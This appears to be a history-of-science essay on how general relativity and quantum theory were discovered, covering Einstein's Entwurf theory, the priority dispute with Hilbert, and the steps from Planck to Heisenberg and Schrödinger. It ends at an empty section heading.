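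*Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) recounts that Einstein needed help with the mathematics and turned to Marcel Grossmann, a friend whose lecture notes had helped him pass his exams as a student. Grossmann introduced him to the tensor calculus that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published in 1900, building on Bernhard Riemann's work on curved spaces. A tensor is an array of quantities that transforms by a fixed rule when the coordinates change. An equation between tensors therefore keeps its form in all coordinates, a property physicists call general covariance. Einstein wanted this property because he mistakenly thought it would make all motion relative.

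Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, reproduce a page of the notebook Einstein kept in Zurich in 1912 and 1913. The Ricci tensor, which measures curvature, appears at the top next to Grossmann's name. Einstein split it into two parts and labelled one of them the probable gravitation tensor. He then rejected that part, but on 4 November 1915, three years after writing the page, he published equations based on it.

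Part of the reason was an assumption left over from 1912. Einstein took for granted that in a weak, static field only the speed of light varies and space itself stays flat. Norton works out what follows. If only c varies, the spatial parts of the Ricci tensor are

R_ik = (1/c) ∂²c/∂x_i∂x_k.

In empty space these must be zero, so c can change only at a constant rate in each direction. But the sun's gravity weakens with distance, so c cannot change at a constant rate around it, and the equations seemed to rule out a field like the sun's. Space near the sun is in fact slightly curved, and the problem disappears without the assumption that it is flat. *A Bottom-Up Derivation of Einstein's Field Equations in Harmonic Gauge* (2026) traces that assumption to the equivalence principle, because Einstein had modeled every static field on the geometry of an accelerating frame.

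Janssen and Renn give a second reason. To check general equations against Newton's, a physicist picks coordinates in which the unwanted terms vanish. Physicists today make this choice again for each problem, since it has no physical meaning. Einstein made it once and built it into the theory, keeping only the shortened equations. He badly wanted the theory to treat centrifugal force as a kind of gravity, but the condition he chose did not hold in rotating coordinates, so the shortened equations could not do this.

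Grossmann reported the rejection in print. Logunov, Mestvirishvili and Petrov note in *How Were the Hilbert-Einstein Equations Discovered?* that he discussed the Ricci tensor in his part of the 1913 paper with Einstein and said it did not reduce to Newton's expression for weak static fields. Anyone who read the paper that year saw the right tensor, along with an expert's statement that it did not work.

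### A theory with the wrong equations

The 1913 paper set out what historians call the *Entwurf* theory, from the German for "outline". It has nearly everything in general relativity except the field equations, which specify how matter determines the metric. Einstein derived different field equations using the method he had learned from the self-moving frame. He started with the main term that Newton's theory required and added the further terms needed to conserve energy and momentum.

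The equations were not generally covariant, and Einstein soon persuaded himself that no acceptable equations could be. In his hole argument, he imagined a region with no matter in it. If the equations are generally covariant, one can shift the field around inside this hole, without changing anything outside it, and get a second solution. The matter outside would then not determine the field inside. He later realized that the two solutions describe the same physical situation, because coordinates have no meaning apart from the metric.

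The *Entwurf* theory had other faults. Mercury's orbit turns slowly, and the pull of the other planets left about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century unexplained. Einstein and Besso calculated in 1913 that the new theory accounted for only 18. The theory also failed to treat rotation as Einstein wanted, although an error in his calculation hid this from him. Norton adds that if space is flat, as Einstein still supposed, the equations allow no static field in empty space, not even the one in an accelerating laboratory. He thinks Einstein probably knew this and kept quiet.

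### The rivals, and what was in print

Max Abraham, a German physicist working in Milan, took up the idea of a variable speed of light and published his own theory in 1912. A history from the University of Helsinki calls it "neither relativistic nor consistent".

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström kept special relativity intact and described gravity with a single potential. By 1913 he had revised his theory to meet Einstein's objections, and the editors of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein consider it a serious competitor to Einstein's *Entwurf* theory, which had no evidence behind it either. Nordström's theory was also much simpler, but it predicted that gravity does not bend light and that Mercury's orbit turns slightly in the wrong direction.

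In February 1914 Einstein and a young Dutch physicist, Adriaan Fokker, submitted a paper that rewrote Nordström's theory in Grossmann's mathematics. Einstein and Fokker (1914), in *Nordström's Theory of Gravitation*, reduced it to the equation

R = κT,

where R is a single number that measures the curvature of spacetime, T is a single number for the matter, and κ is a constant. This was a generally covariant theory of gravity as curvature, published eighteen months before Einstein's own. Nordström's spacetime differs from a flat one only by a stretching factor at each point, and such a factor leaves the paths of light unchanged, which is why light does not bend. Einstein and Fokker even added that Grossmann's published reason for rejecting the Ricci tensor did not hold up. Yet Einstein stayed with the *Entwurf* equations for another year and a half.

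The German physicist Gustav Mie instead tried to explain all matter as electromagnetic fields, using a modified version of Maxwell's equations. His programme became important because Hilbert took it up.

| In print by the end of | Physics | Mathematics | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Special relativity; bodies fall alike to better than one part in ten million; Mercury's 43 arcseconds | Riemann's geometry; tensor calculus | A link between gravity and acceleration |
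| 1911 | The equivalence principle; clocks slowed by gravity; light bending of 0.83 arcseconds | Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional spacetime | The metric as the gravitational field |
| 1913 | The *Entwurf* theory; theories by Abraham, Nordström and Mie | The Ricci tensor as a candidate, rejected | The right field equations |
| October 1915 | Einstein and Fokker's version of Nordström's theory; the hole argument | A general method for deriving field equations that conserve energy | The right field equations; the explanation of Mercury's orbit |

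The last two rows lack nearly the same things, although two years of hard work separate them. By October 1915 Einstein no longer believed his published equations, but only his correspondents knew this.

### November 1915

In September 1915 Einstein checked the rotation problem again and found his mistake. In October he saw that his proof that the *Entwurf* equations were the only possible ones was also wrong. He then sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks.

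On 4 November he returned to the candidate from the notebook. A week later he made the equations generally covariant by supposing that all matter is electromagnetic, an idea close to Mie's. On 18 November he calculated the motion of Mercury. The formula for the extra turn in each orbit is

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is Newton's constant, M the mass of the sun, a the average radius of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. The planet goes round about 415 times a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, with nothing adjusted to fit.

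This calculation also showed him that space near the sun is not flat, which doubled his prediction of how much the sun bends light. The 1911 formula, 2GM/(c²R), where R is the sun's radius, gives 0.87 arcseconds with modern values. The 1915 formula, 4GM/(c²R), gives 1.75 arcseconds. Half of the bending comes from the slowing of clocks and half from the curvature of space. An expedition had gone to the Crimea in August 1914 to test the earlier prediction, but the outbreak of war stopped it. A good measurement would have found about twice the predicted bending, and Einstein might have learned a year earlier that something was wrong with his assumption of flat space.

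On 25 November he dropped the assumption about electromagnetic matter and added one term instead:

R_μν = −κ(T_μν − ½g_μν T).

Here R_μν is the Ricci tensor, g_μν the metric, T_μν the energy and momentum of matter, and T a single number obtained from T_μν. Physicists still use these field equations.

### Hilbert's five days

David Hilbert, the most eminent mathematician in Göttingen, had invited Einstein to lecture there that summer. Hilbert then began combining the *Entwurf* theory with Mie's. He also found an error in Einstein's 1914 paper. *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012) reports that Einstein sent Hilbert the proofs of his new paper on 7 November. On 20 November, five days before Einstein's last paper, Hilbert presented his own paper to the Göttingen academy. The printed version contains the correct field equations, and for decades many physicists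 and historians believed that Hilbert had found them first.

Renn and Stachel (2007), in *Hilbert's Foundation of Physics*, describe the evidence that they and Leo Corry published against this in 1997. In the surviving printer's proofs of his paper, stamped 6 December 1915, Hilbert did not write out the field equations. Because he had accepted Einstein's hole argument, he also added four conditions that picked out special coordinates, so his theory was not generally covariant. The published paper is still dated 20 November, but it came out in March 1916, contains the equations, omits the four conditions and cites Einstein's paper of 25 November.

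Friedwart Winterberg objected that the 1997 article had not mentioned that someone had cut away part of a sheet of Hilbert's proofs (*On The Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute*). Sauer (2005), in *Einstein Equations and Hilbert Action*, tried to work out what the missing piece contained. It had room for about ten lines. The surrounding text refers back to an equation numbered 17 and to two quantities that Hilbert must have introduced on the missing piece, and these would have left hardly any room for the field equations. Sauer concludes that the field equations were almost certainly not on it.

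A better objection from Logunov and his colleagues is that Hilbert did not need to write the equations out, because they follow from a single quantity he had specified, built from the curvature. Under his assumptions, the result can only have the form R_μν + αg_μν R, and the conservation of energy and momentum fixes α at −½. They regard this derivation as an exercise for a first-year student. Sauer agrees that the proofs already contain the correct equations implicitly, but he thinks Hilbert worked out the explicit version only after seeing Einstein's.

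Logunov and his colleagues are right about the mathematics, but a theory with the right equations and four extra restrictions is not general relativity. Historians now generally agree that Einstein could not have taken his final term from Hilbert's paper, but they still disagree about how much Hilbert took from Einstein's. Hilbert's starting point matters more to the question of how incremental the discovery was. He began with Einstein's metric, Einstein's problem and even Einstein's mistaken hole argument, so the only step he came close to duplicating was the last.

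### Arch and scaffold

Later in life, Einstein said he had found the equations by looking for the most mathematically natural ones. Janssen and Renn think this is highly misleading. They compare the *Entwurf* theory to a scaffold that holds up the stones of an arch until the arch can support itself.

In 1914 Einstein developed a general method for deriving field equations from a single expression, called a Lagrangian, in a way that conserves energy and momentum. The *Entwurf* Lagrangian was roughly the square of the gravitational field, a form copied from electromagnetism. Einstein had defined that field as the rate of change of the metric, which seemed obvious because an electric field is the rate of change of a potential. In 1915 he replaced this definition with a sum of three such rates of change, which mathematicians call a Christoffel symbol. He changed nothing else, and the method now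 produced the equations he had rejected in the notebook. In the first November paper he called the old definition "a fateful prejudice", and he told a colleague that changing it had been the key to the solution.

On this account, the two years Einstein spent on the wrong theory were useful, because when he returned to the candidate he had a way of showing that it conserved energy, which he had lacked in 1912. *Einstein, Evolution of Knowledge, and the Anthropocene* (2025) sets out Renn's wider view that science often advances without abrupt paradigm shifts, by reorganising provisional theories like Einstein's wrong one. This view fits 1913 to 1915 well but 1907 less well, because no provisional theory led up to the equivalence principle.

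Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, puts more weight on the mathematics. He distinguishes a physical strategy, in which Einstein started from energy conservation and Newton's theory and built equations to fit them, from a mathematical one, in which he started from the natural tensors and checked whether they made physical sense. Einstein tried both in the notebook, and when they gave different answers, he trusted the physics. He came to believe that neglecting mathematical simplicity had delayed him by three years and almost lost him priority. He relied on it heavily for the rest of his life in his unsuccessful search for a unified theory.

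Janssen and Renn favour the view that the physical strategy brought Einstein back in October 1915, but they admit that the evidence is inconclusive and that he needed both strategies to be confident of the result. Einstein himself seems to have drawn the wrong lesson from the episode, because the natural tensor was available in 1912 but didn't help him until he had the physics to go with it.

### Could anyone else have done it?

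Leopold Infeld, who worked with Einstein in Princeton in the 1930s, recalled suggesting to him that others would soon have found special relativity. Einstein agreed but doubted that anyone would yet have found the general theory. He made a similar point in 1950, writing to Max von Laue that without the equivalence principle "no reasonable person" would have connected curvature with gravity.

Particle physicists later made that connection by another route. In quantum theory each field has a particle, whose spin determines how the force behaves. Gravity has a long range, so its particle must be massless. Spin 1 makes like charges repel, as in electromagnetism. Spin 0 gives attraction but doesn't bend light, as in Nordström's theory. That leaves spin 2, whose source has to be energy and momentum. But the gravitational field also carries energy, so it must be a source too. Including this in the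 equations adds a term, which itself carries energy and requires another term, and so on in an infinite series that adds up to Einstein's equations.

Richard Feynman taught this route at Caltech in 1962 and 1963, asking his students to imagine scientists on Venus who knew particle physics but had never heard of general relativity. Steven Weinberg derived the equations from quantum principles in 1965, and in 1970 Stanley Deser found a way to sum the series in one step. None of them assumed curved spacetime or the equivalence principle, so Einstein was wrong if he meant that there was no other way to find the equations.

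All three knew the result they were aiming for, however, so their derivations are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody would keep adding terms to an infinite series so confidently without knowing that the sum was beautiful. The derivations start from equations for a free particle of spin 2, which date from 1939, so this route could hardly have produced the theory before the 1940s, and the 1960s seem more likely. By then physicists could also measure that clocks run slower at the bottom of a tower than at the top, and they would have needed to explain the result.

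Pitts (2016), in *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability*, points out that the two routes overlap, since Einstein also relied on energy conservation, Newton's theory and the analogy with electromagnetism. Pitts also finds that the *Entwurf* theory contains fields with negative energy, which would probably make it unstable. A particle physicist of the 1930s could have rejected it for that reason alone.

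Nordström's work suggests a shorter delay. He began with the most conservative theory he could find and ended with one that describes a curved spacetime. Norton tells this story partly to ask what would have happened without Einstein, but he notes that Einstein pressed Nordström at every stage, and it was Einstein who recognized the curvature. Without Einstein, physicists in 1914 would probably have had a simple, consistent theory of gravity that was wrong, and little reason to look for a better one until an eclipse expedition measured the bending of light.

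### General relativity on the four measures

How many of general relativity's ingredients were already in print depends heavily on the date. At the end of 1906, the mathematics had been published but the central physical idea had not. By the end of 1913, almost every ingredient was in print, including the Ricci tensor. But Einstein had supplied most of the new ones himself, so a high count for 1913 mainly reflects how much of the discovery he had already made. By contrast, other people had published the ingredients of special relativity.

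General relativity required a deeper revision of physicists' ideas than special relativity had in 1905. They had to stop thinking of gravity as a force acting in a fixed space and accept that coordinates have no physical meaning by themselves. Einstein also had to give up several beliefs he had added along the way, such as that space around the sun was flat and that the hole argument was sound. These beliefs delayed him more than anything he had inherited from Newton.

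Einstein's lead time was probably much shorter for the final equations than for the framework. Once the *Entwurf* theory was in print, others could complete it, and Hilbert would probably have done so within months. Without Einstein, the framework itself, with the metric as the gravitational field, might have taken anywhere from about five years, if an eclipse result had led someone beyond Nordström's theory, to fifty. These are guesses, but even the low end is longer than the likely figure for special relativity, and no one else is known to have been working on the idea.

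The search is unusually well documented. It lasted eight years and included at least three published theories that failed. Einstein also wrote down a correct candidate, rejected it, and recovered it three years later. He and Grossmann took a few months at most to generate that candidate, and the rest of the time was spent learning to recognize that it was correct.

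## Historians on quantum theory: a revolution spread over twenty-five years and many people

Quantum theory is the physics of light, atoms and the particles inside them. In it, an atom can have only certain energies, light and matter both behave partly like waves and partly like particles, and the equations give probabilities where older theories gave definite outcomes. Unlike general relativity, which was mostly the work of one man, quantum theory needed essential steps from about a dozen people, several of whom disliked the result. Max Planck published its first formula in October 1900, and physicists finished the basic theory between 1925 and 1927.

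The fullest recent history is *Constructing Quantum Mechanics*, two volumes by the physicist Anthony Duncan and the historian Michel Janssen. In a review of both volumes, *Charting the hybrid architectural style of quantum theory*, French (2024) explains that Duncan and Janssen reject Kuhn's picture of paradigm shifts. They prefer the image of an arch and scaffold, which Janssen and Renn also applied to Einstein's *Entwurf* theory.

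### Planck's interpolation

If you heat a closed oven and look in through a small hole, the light you see depends only on the temperature, not on what the walls are made of. Physicists call this light black-body radiation. In the 1890s experimenters at Germany's national measurement institute in Berlin recorded how bright it was at each wavelength. Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula in 1896 that fit all their data.

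Planck wanted to derive Wien's formula from basic principles. Since the walls make no difference, he imagined the simplest possible ones, made of tiny electrical oscillators that each vibrate at one frequency ν. Maxwell's theory told him how bright the light must be if an oscillator has average energy U, so he only needed to know how U depends on the temperature T. Others tried to find this directly. Planck (1943), in *The history of the discovery of the physical quantum of action*, recalled that he studied the oscillator's entropy S, a quantity that never decreases overall in any natural process. Hardly anyone else cared about entropy, so he could work in peace. Entropy is linked to temperature by

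dS/dU = 1/T.

In May 1899 Planck thought he had shown that Wien's law followed from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy cannot decrease. *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory* (Klein, 1961) describes how he realized by March 1900 that the second law requires only that d²S/dU² be negative, which allows infinitely many formulas, but found another argument for Wien's. Experimenters then reached longer wavelengths, where Wien's law failed. According to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026), Heinrich Rubens visited Planck at home on 7 October and described his new measurements. At long wavelengths the brightness was proportional to the temperature.

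Planck had a new formula by 19 October. Under Wien's law, an oscillator's energy is U = aν e^(−bν/T), where a and b are constants. Solving for 1/T and differentiating gives

d²S/dU² = −1/(bνU).

Rubens's measurements implied that U = CT, where C is another constant. Then 1/T = C/U, and

d²S/dU² = −C/U².

The simplest expression that behaves like the Wien result when U is small and like Rubens's when U is large is

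d²S/dU² = −α/(U(β + U)).

Integrating it once gives

1/T = (α/β) ln(1 + β/U),

with no added constant, because U must grow without limit as T does. Solving for U gives

U = β/(e^(β/αT) − 1).

This is Planck's law if α = k and β = hν, where k and h are constants of nature that Planck identified in December. Rubens checked the formula against his data the same night and told Planck the next morning that it fit.

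The new formula differs from Wien's only by the −1. At 1,000 °C, the two agree to within one part in a hundred million for orange light. But at a wavelength of 51 micrometres, which Rubens had reached, Planck's formula gives five times as much radiation as Wien's.

Nauenberg (2016), in *Max Planck and the birth of the quantum hypothesis*, calls it "purely accidental" that Planck's formula turned out to be exact, since Planck had no argument against adding terms with higher powers of U. Other expressions have the same two limits, such as −α/(U√(β² + U²)), which leads to U = β/sinh(β/αT). But if you fit both formulas to the short wavelengths, this one predicts half as much radiation as Planck's at the long ones, so experiments could tell them apart. Klein reports that Rubens and his colleague Ferdinand Kurlbaum compared five published formulas with their data, and only Planck's and one other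 fit. The other contained an exponent of 1.3 that its inventors had chosen to make it fit.

Planck's later accounts may also be tidier than what he did. *On an Improvement of Wien's Equation for the Spectrum* (Planck, 1900), which he read that October, begins with the new measurements but never gives the 1/U² limit. He says he had been constructing "completely arbitrary expressions" for the entropy and liked the one he presented because it was simple, agreed with Wien's at low energies and made the entropy a logarithm, as probability theory suggested.

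### What the December derivation added

Planck now had a formula that worked, but he could not explain why. He turned to Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical account of entropy, which he had long distrusted. Boltzmann had related the entropy of a state to W, the number of microscopic arrangements that produce it. Planck wrote this as S = k ln W.

To count arrangements, Planck divided the total energy of N oscillators into P equal elements of size ε. Three elements can go into two oscillators in four ways: 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3. In general,

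W = (N + P − 1)!/(P!(N − 1)!).

When N and P are large, the entropy of one oscillator comes out as

S = k[(1 + U/ε) ln(1 + U/ε) − (U/ε) ln(U/ε)].

Differentiating this twice gives −k/(U(ε + U)), which is the October guess. An older result of Wien's requires ε to be proportional to frequency, so ε = hν.

Nauenberg thinks Planck probably worked backwards, knowing the answer before he chose what to count. A week after the October meeting, Planck wrote to one of the experimenters that the entropy implied by his formula looked very much like expressions from probability theory.

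Still, the derivation explained the formula and turned two fitted numbers into constants that apply outside radiation. Planck used one of them, k, to calculate the charge of the electron in *On the theory of the Energy Distribution Law of the Normal Spectrum* (Planck, 1900), and got 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. J. J. Thomson had recently measured 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the modern value is 4.80 × 10⁻¹⁰. Klein was convinced that these constants, more than the radiation law, persuaded Planck that his energy elements were worth keeping.

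Boltzmann had come close to Planck's formula in 1877. To make counting easier, he imagined a gas whose molecules could only have energies of 0, ε, 2ε and so on, and then let ε shrink to zero. Nauenberg points out that Boltzmann's paper gives the average energy as U = εx/(1 − x), but works out how x depends on temperature only for vanishing ε. For a fixed ε, x = e^(−ε/kT), so a few more lines of algebra would have produced Planck's formula twenty-three years early. But Boltzmann regarded ε as a fiction, and before the black-body measurements nobody had a reason to keep it above zero.

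### Did Planck believe in quanta?

Klein showed that, contrary to many textbooks, Planck did not introduce quanta to avoid the "ultraviolet catastrophe". That name, which dates from 1911, refers to the prediction of nineteenth-century physics that a hot oven should contain infinite energy at high frequencies. Lord Rayleigh had published the reasoning behind the prediction in a two-page note in June 1900, but hardly anyone realized what it implied, and Planck never cited it. Klein thinks Planck had probably seen the note and that it was just as well he wasn't constrained by it, so published work can hinder a discovery as well as contribute to it.

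In his 1978 book on black-body theory, Kuhn argued that in 1900 Planck did not think an oscillator's energy was restricted to whole multiples of hν. On this reading, Planck's energy elements were a way of counting, as they had been for Boltzmann. Kuhn credited Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest with first proposing real discontinuity, in 1906. His evidence was that Planck had used Maxwell's theory, in which energy varies continuously, to relate the oscillators to the light. In his 1906 lectures, Planck also described the elements as ranges of energy rather than fixed values.

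Klein did not accept this, and the physicist Res Jost attacked it fiercely. Darrigol reviews the dispute in *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000). He finds a flaw in Kuhn's argument, because if Planck had followed Boltzmann faithfully, ε would have dropped out and left Rayleigh's formula. But he agrees with Kuhn's conclusion. He thinks Planck left the inner workings of his oscillators open and had no definite opinion about what the elements meant. His evidence includes a sentence that other historians seldom quote, in which Planck says to take a nearby whole number if the total energy divided by ε is not a whole number. Such rounding should be unnecessary if oscillators could hold only whole elements.

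Nauenberg replies that Planck called the division of energy into a definite number of equal parts the most essential point of the calculation. He did, but Boltzmann's counting also needed equal parts. The rounding sentence isn't conclusive either, since Planck had started from an arbitrary total. Kuhn and Darrigol probably have the better case, especially as Planck wrote in 1931 that the quanta were "purely a formal assumption" to which he had not given much thought. Duncan and Janssen also find nothing in his papers of 1900 and 1901 to suggest that he saw a need to overhaul physics. If this reading is right, Planck's famous step in 1900 was rather conservative.

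Einstein took the radical one. In 1905 he considered light that obeys Wien's law, with frequency ν and total energy E. If its volume changes from V₀ to V, its entropy changes by

k(E/hν) ln(V/V₀).

When a gas of n particles goes from volume V₀ to V at constant temperature, its entropy changes by kn ln(V/V₀). Einstein found that the entropy of light depends on volume in the same way, and concluded that light behaves as if it consisted of E/hν separate particles, or light quanta. *The Quasi-History of Early Quantum Theory* stresses that this argument rests on Wien's law, not Planck's. In 1906 Einstein showed that Planck's derivation of his law makes sense only if oscillators have discrete energies.

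Kuhn saw this as a sudden switch to a new paradigm. But in another essay from the collection that includes Darrigol's, Jochen Büttner, Jürgen Renn and Matthias Schemmel use Einstein's letters to show that he had been worrying about Planck's oscillators since about 1900. In March 1901 he was already trying to connect them with how solids absorb heat, the subject of his 1907 quantum paper. Büttner, Renn and Schemmel also find little sign of a crisis before 1906. Physicists did not widely accept that the foundations of physics needed revising until the 1911 Solvay conference, so the crisis seems to have come after the revolution, not before it as Kuhn's scheme requires.

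### Bohr's atom and its ingredients

In 1911 Ernest Rutherford concluded that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus with electrons around it, based on how alpha particles bounced off thin metal foil. According to Maxwell's theory, such an atom should collapse, because a circling electron would give off light, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus in about a hundred-billionth of a second.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had several partial answers to draw on. Arthur Haas in Vienna had brought Planck's constant into the atom in 1910, using Thomson's older model. He set the electron's electrical energy e²/r equal to hν, where ν is its orbital frequency, and found

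r = h²/(4π²me²),

where e and m are the electron's charge and mass. This is the radius that Bohr later gave for hydrogen. Haas hoped to explain h from the size of the atom, though, and not the other way round. In 1912 John William Nicholson in Cambridge proposed that the angular momentum of an atom comes in multiples of h/2π. He had matched many unexplained lines in the light of nebulae and the sun's corona to vibrating rings of electrons in elements that do not exist.

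The remaining ingredient was much older. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, had found a formula for hydrogen's visible spectral lines, the particular frequencies of light it gives off. It amounts to

ν = R(1/2² − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5 and so on.

Bohr had been working on the atom for months without considering spectra. Early in 1913 a colleague asked how his theory accounted for them, and Bohr later said everything became clear once he saw Balmer's formula.

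His theory is short. An electron in a circular orbit obeys mv² = e²/r. If its angular momentum mvr can only be nh/2π, its energy can only be

E = −2π²me⁴/(n²h²).

When the electron jumps to a lower orbit, the atom gives off light whose frequency is the lost energy divided by h. For jumps that end at n = 2, this gives Balmer's formula, with R = 2π²me⁴/h³. Using the values of m, e and h available in 1913, Bohr calculated R as 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second. The measured value was 3.29 × 10¹⁵.

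Almost everything in this calculation was already in print. Bohr contributed mainly by giving up two beliefs. He assumed without explanation that an electron in an allowed orbit gives off no light, and he separated the frequency of the light from the frequency of the orbit. Nicholson, like nearly everyone else, had linked the two frequencies because in every earlier theory light had the frequency of whatever was vibrating.

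Duncan and Janssen, whom French quotes, think Bohr was also lucky to work without precise data, since later measurements kept causing problems for his model. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild drew Arnold Sommerfeld's attention to a branch of mechanics that astronomers used for planetary orbits, and Sommerfeld used it to extend the model. The extended theory correctly explained how an electric field splits hydrogen's spectral lines, even though it left out electron spin, because the errors happened to cancel. Such successes made a theory with the wrong foundations look better than it was.

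### From the bending of light to matrices

Duncan and Janssen treat the study of dispersion as what led to the new mechanics. Dispersion is the separation of colours by a prism, which happens because glass bends light of different frequencies by different amounts. The amount of bending changes sharply near the frequencies that the atoms absorb. In the older theory, electrons vibrated at these frequencies, but in Bohr's theory the frequencies corresponded to jumps between orbits, and no electron moved at them.

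The frequency of the emitted light does approach the electron's orbital frequency when the orbits are large. When hydrogen's electron jumps from orbit 100 to orbit 99, the light's frequency is only about 1.5% higher than the electron's frequency in the starting orbit. For a jump from orbit 2 to orbit 1, it is three times as high. Bohr used this convergence as a guide in his correspondence principle, which says that a quantum formula should turn into the classical one for large orbits.

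In 1924 Hendrik Kramers, Bohr's assistant in Copenhagen, used this principle to repair the formula for dispersion. He replaced orbital frequencies with jump frequencies, and rates of change along a continuous range of orbits with differences between separate ones. The resulting formula no longer contained orbits, and every quantity in it belonged to a pair of states. Kramers and the young German physicist Werner Heisenberg then worked out the details.

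John Van Vleck had reached similar results at the University of Minnesota. Duncan and Janssen, in *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*, say he wrote his two-part paper of October 1924 in virtual isolation, and find it much easier to follow than Kramers and Heisenberg's. They ask why he did not go on to invent the new mechanics himself. He was certainly busy writing a long survey of the old quantum theory, which appeared in 1926 just as that theory became obsolete. But he was also like Poincaré in having most of the mathematics without drawing the conclusion.

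Heisenberg drew it in the summer of 1925, partly on the island of Helgoland, where he had gone to escape hay fever. He kept the classical equation of motion and changed what its symbols meant. An electron's position x was no longer a number that varies with time but a table of numbers, one for each pair of states. To use the equation, he had to know how to multiply such tables. The frequencies of atomic light suggested a rule, since a jump from state 3 to state 2 and another from 2 to 1 have frequencies that add up to that of the direct jump from 3 to 1. The entry for a pair of states in the product must therefore collect every route through an intermediate state:

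(xy)ₘₙ = xₘ₁y₁ₙ + xₘ₂y₂ₙ + xₘ₃y₃ₙ + …

With this rule xy and yx are generally different, which worried Heisenberg. His professor in Göttingen, Max Born, recognized the tables as matrices, which mathematicians had studied since the 1850s. Born and Pascual Jordan found that position q and momentum p satisfy

pq − qp = h/2πi,

where i is the square root of −1. The three men set out the full theory, matrix mechanics, that November.

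In Cambridge, Paul Dirac read Heisenberg's paper before it was published and noticed that xy − yx resembles the Poisson bracket, an expression from nineteenth-century mechanics. He derived the same relation and built a more general theory around it. Duncan and Janssen call this step a generalization of the classical structure. French objects that it was an analogy, and that Dirac still had to work out where Planck's constant belonged. Dirac worked independently of Born and Jordan, but his work depended on Heisenberg's.

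### A second route to the same theory

Louis de Broglie proposed in his 1924 doctoral thesis that every particle has a wave with wavelength h/mv. If a whole number of waves must fit round an orbit, then 2πr = nh/mv, which rearranges to mvr = nh/2π. This is Bohr's rule, which had no explanation until then.

Erwin Schrödinger, in Zurich, noticed the thesis because Einstein cited it in a paper on gases. Schrödinger knew the work of William Rowan Hamilton, who had shown in the 1830s that the paths of particles and rays of light obey equations of the same form. Rays are only an approximation to waves, so ordinary mechanics might also be an approximation to a wave theory. In January 1926 Schrödinger submitted a wave equation that gives the energy levels of hydrogen, ten days after Wolfgang Pauli submitted a derivation of the same levels from matrix mechanics.

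The two theories looked completely different. Heisenberg's had tables and discontinuous jumps, while Schrödinger's had a continuous wave ψ spread through space. In March 1926 Schrödinger showed how they are connected. Let q mean "multiply by x" and let p mean "differentiate with respect to x and multiply by h/2πi". By the product rule, the derivative of xψ is ψ + x(dψ/dx), so

p(qψ) − q(pψ) = (h/2πi)ψ.

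This is Born and Jordan's relation. An integral involving the waves for any two states also gives the corresponding entry in Heisenberg's table. Pauli, and Carl Eckart in California, independently found the connection within months, and John von Neumann made it rigorous in 1927.

Both routes started from Planck's constant, Bohr's energy levels and Hamilton's mechanics, so they were not fully independent. But Schrödinger took nothing from Heisenberg's theory, which he found repellent, and reached an equivalent one six months later. Neither theory of relativity had a comparable second route.

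### The spinning electron

Many spectral lines are actually two lines close together. To account for this and other puzzles, Pauli gave each electron an extra property with two possible values, but he refused to give it a physical picture. In January 1925 Ralph Kronig, a twenty-year-old visiting Germany from Columbia University, read a letter of Pauli's about it and thought that the electron might be spinning on its axis, in one direction or the other. He calculated the gap between the paired lines and got the right pattern, but the gap was twice the right size. Pauli told him that the idea was witty but had nothing to do with reality. Physicists in Copenhagen were no more encouraging, and Kronig did not publish.

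That October George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit had the same idea in Leiden. Lorentz, by then retired, pointed out that if an electron were a solid ball of the size physicists then assumed, its surface would have to move at more than a hundred times the speed of light. Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit wanted to withdraw their note, but Ehrenfest, their teacher, had already sent it off and said that they were young enough to afford a stupidity. They learned about the factor of two only later, when Heisenberg asked how they had got rid of it. Early in 1926 Llewellyn Thomas traced it to an effect of special relativity that everyone had overlooked.

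The critics were right that electrons are not little spinning balls and that Kronig's calculation gave the wrong number. Kronig knew the objections and had taken his idea to Pauli, a formidable critic. Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit knew fewer of the objections, and their teacher was willing to risk being wrong. The criticism delayed the idea of electron spin by only nine months, because other people were working on the same spectra.

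### A revolution without a revolutionary

By 1927 physicists had given up continuous energy, definite orbits and the idea that the present state of the world fixes its future. But each of the people who made the main steps held on to something that the finished theory abandoned or reinterpreted.

| Date | Physicist | New step | What the physicist kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Planck | Energy elements of size hν | Continuous energy, if Kuhn and Darrigol are right |
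| 1905–06 | Einstein | Light quanta and discrete oscillators | Laws that leave nothing to chance |
| 1913 | Bohr | Allowed orbits and jumps | Light as a continuous wave |
| 1925 | Heisenberg | Tables in place of orbits | The form of the classical equations |
| 1926 | Schrödinger | The wave equation | Continuous change without jumps |

In 1926, Born proposed that the square of the wave's size gives the probability of finding a particle at each place. Schrödinger had come close to this idea by calling the square a weight, but he hoped the waves themselves were real.

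So a series of limited steps can add up to a paradigm shift that no one person made or even wanted. Kuhn could accept this, since his paradigms belong to communities, but his account of how the change happens fits less well. In *Building the Cathedral of Quantum Mechanics*, Janssen (2025) contrasts it with his own account, in which the new mechanics used parts of the old theory as scaffolding rather than rising from its ruins. Kramers, for example, got his formula by altering a classical one. French adds that Duncan and Janssen needed another metaphor for what came next. Von Neumann and others kept matrix and wave mechanics and built on top of them, as later generations add to a cathedral.

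The scaffold metaphor describes well how quantum theory was built, but it can make the steps look more alike than they were. Planck made a tiny change to Wien's formula, and physicists needed a decade to appreciate what it meant. Heisenberg's reinterpretation of position was a large break, even though it built on Kramers's work. A reader could not have judged which step mattered most from the length of a derivation or the number of new symbols in it.

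### How incremental was quantum theory?

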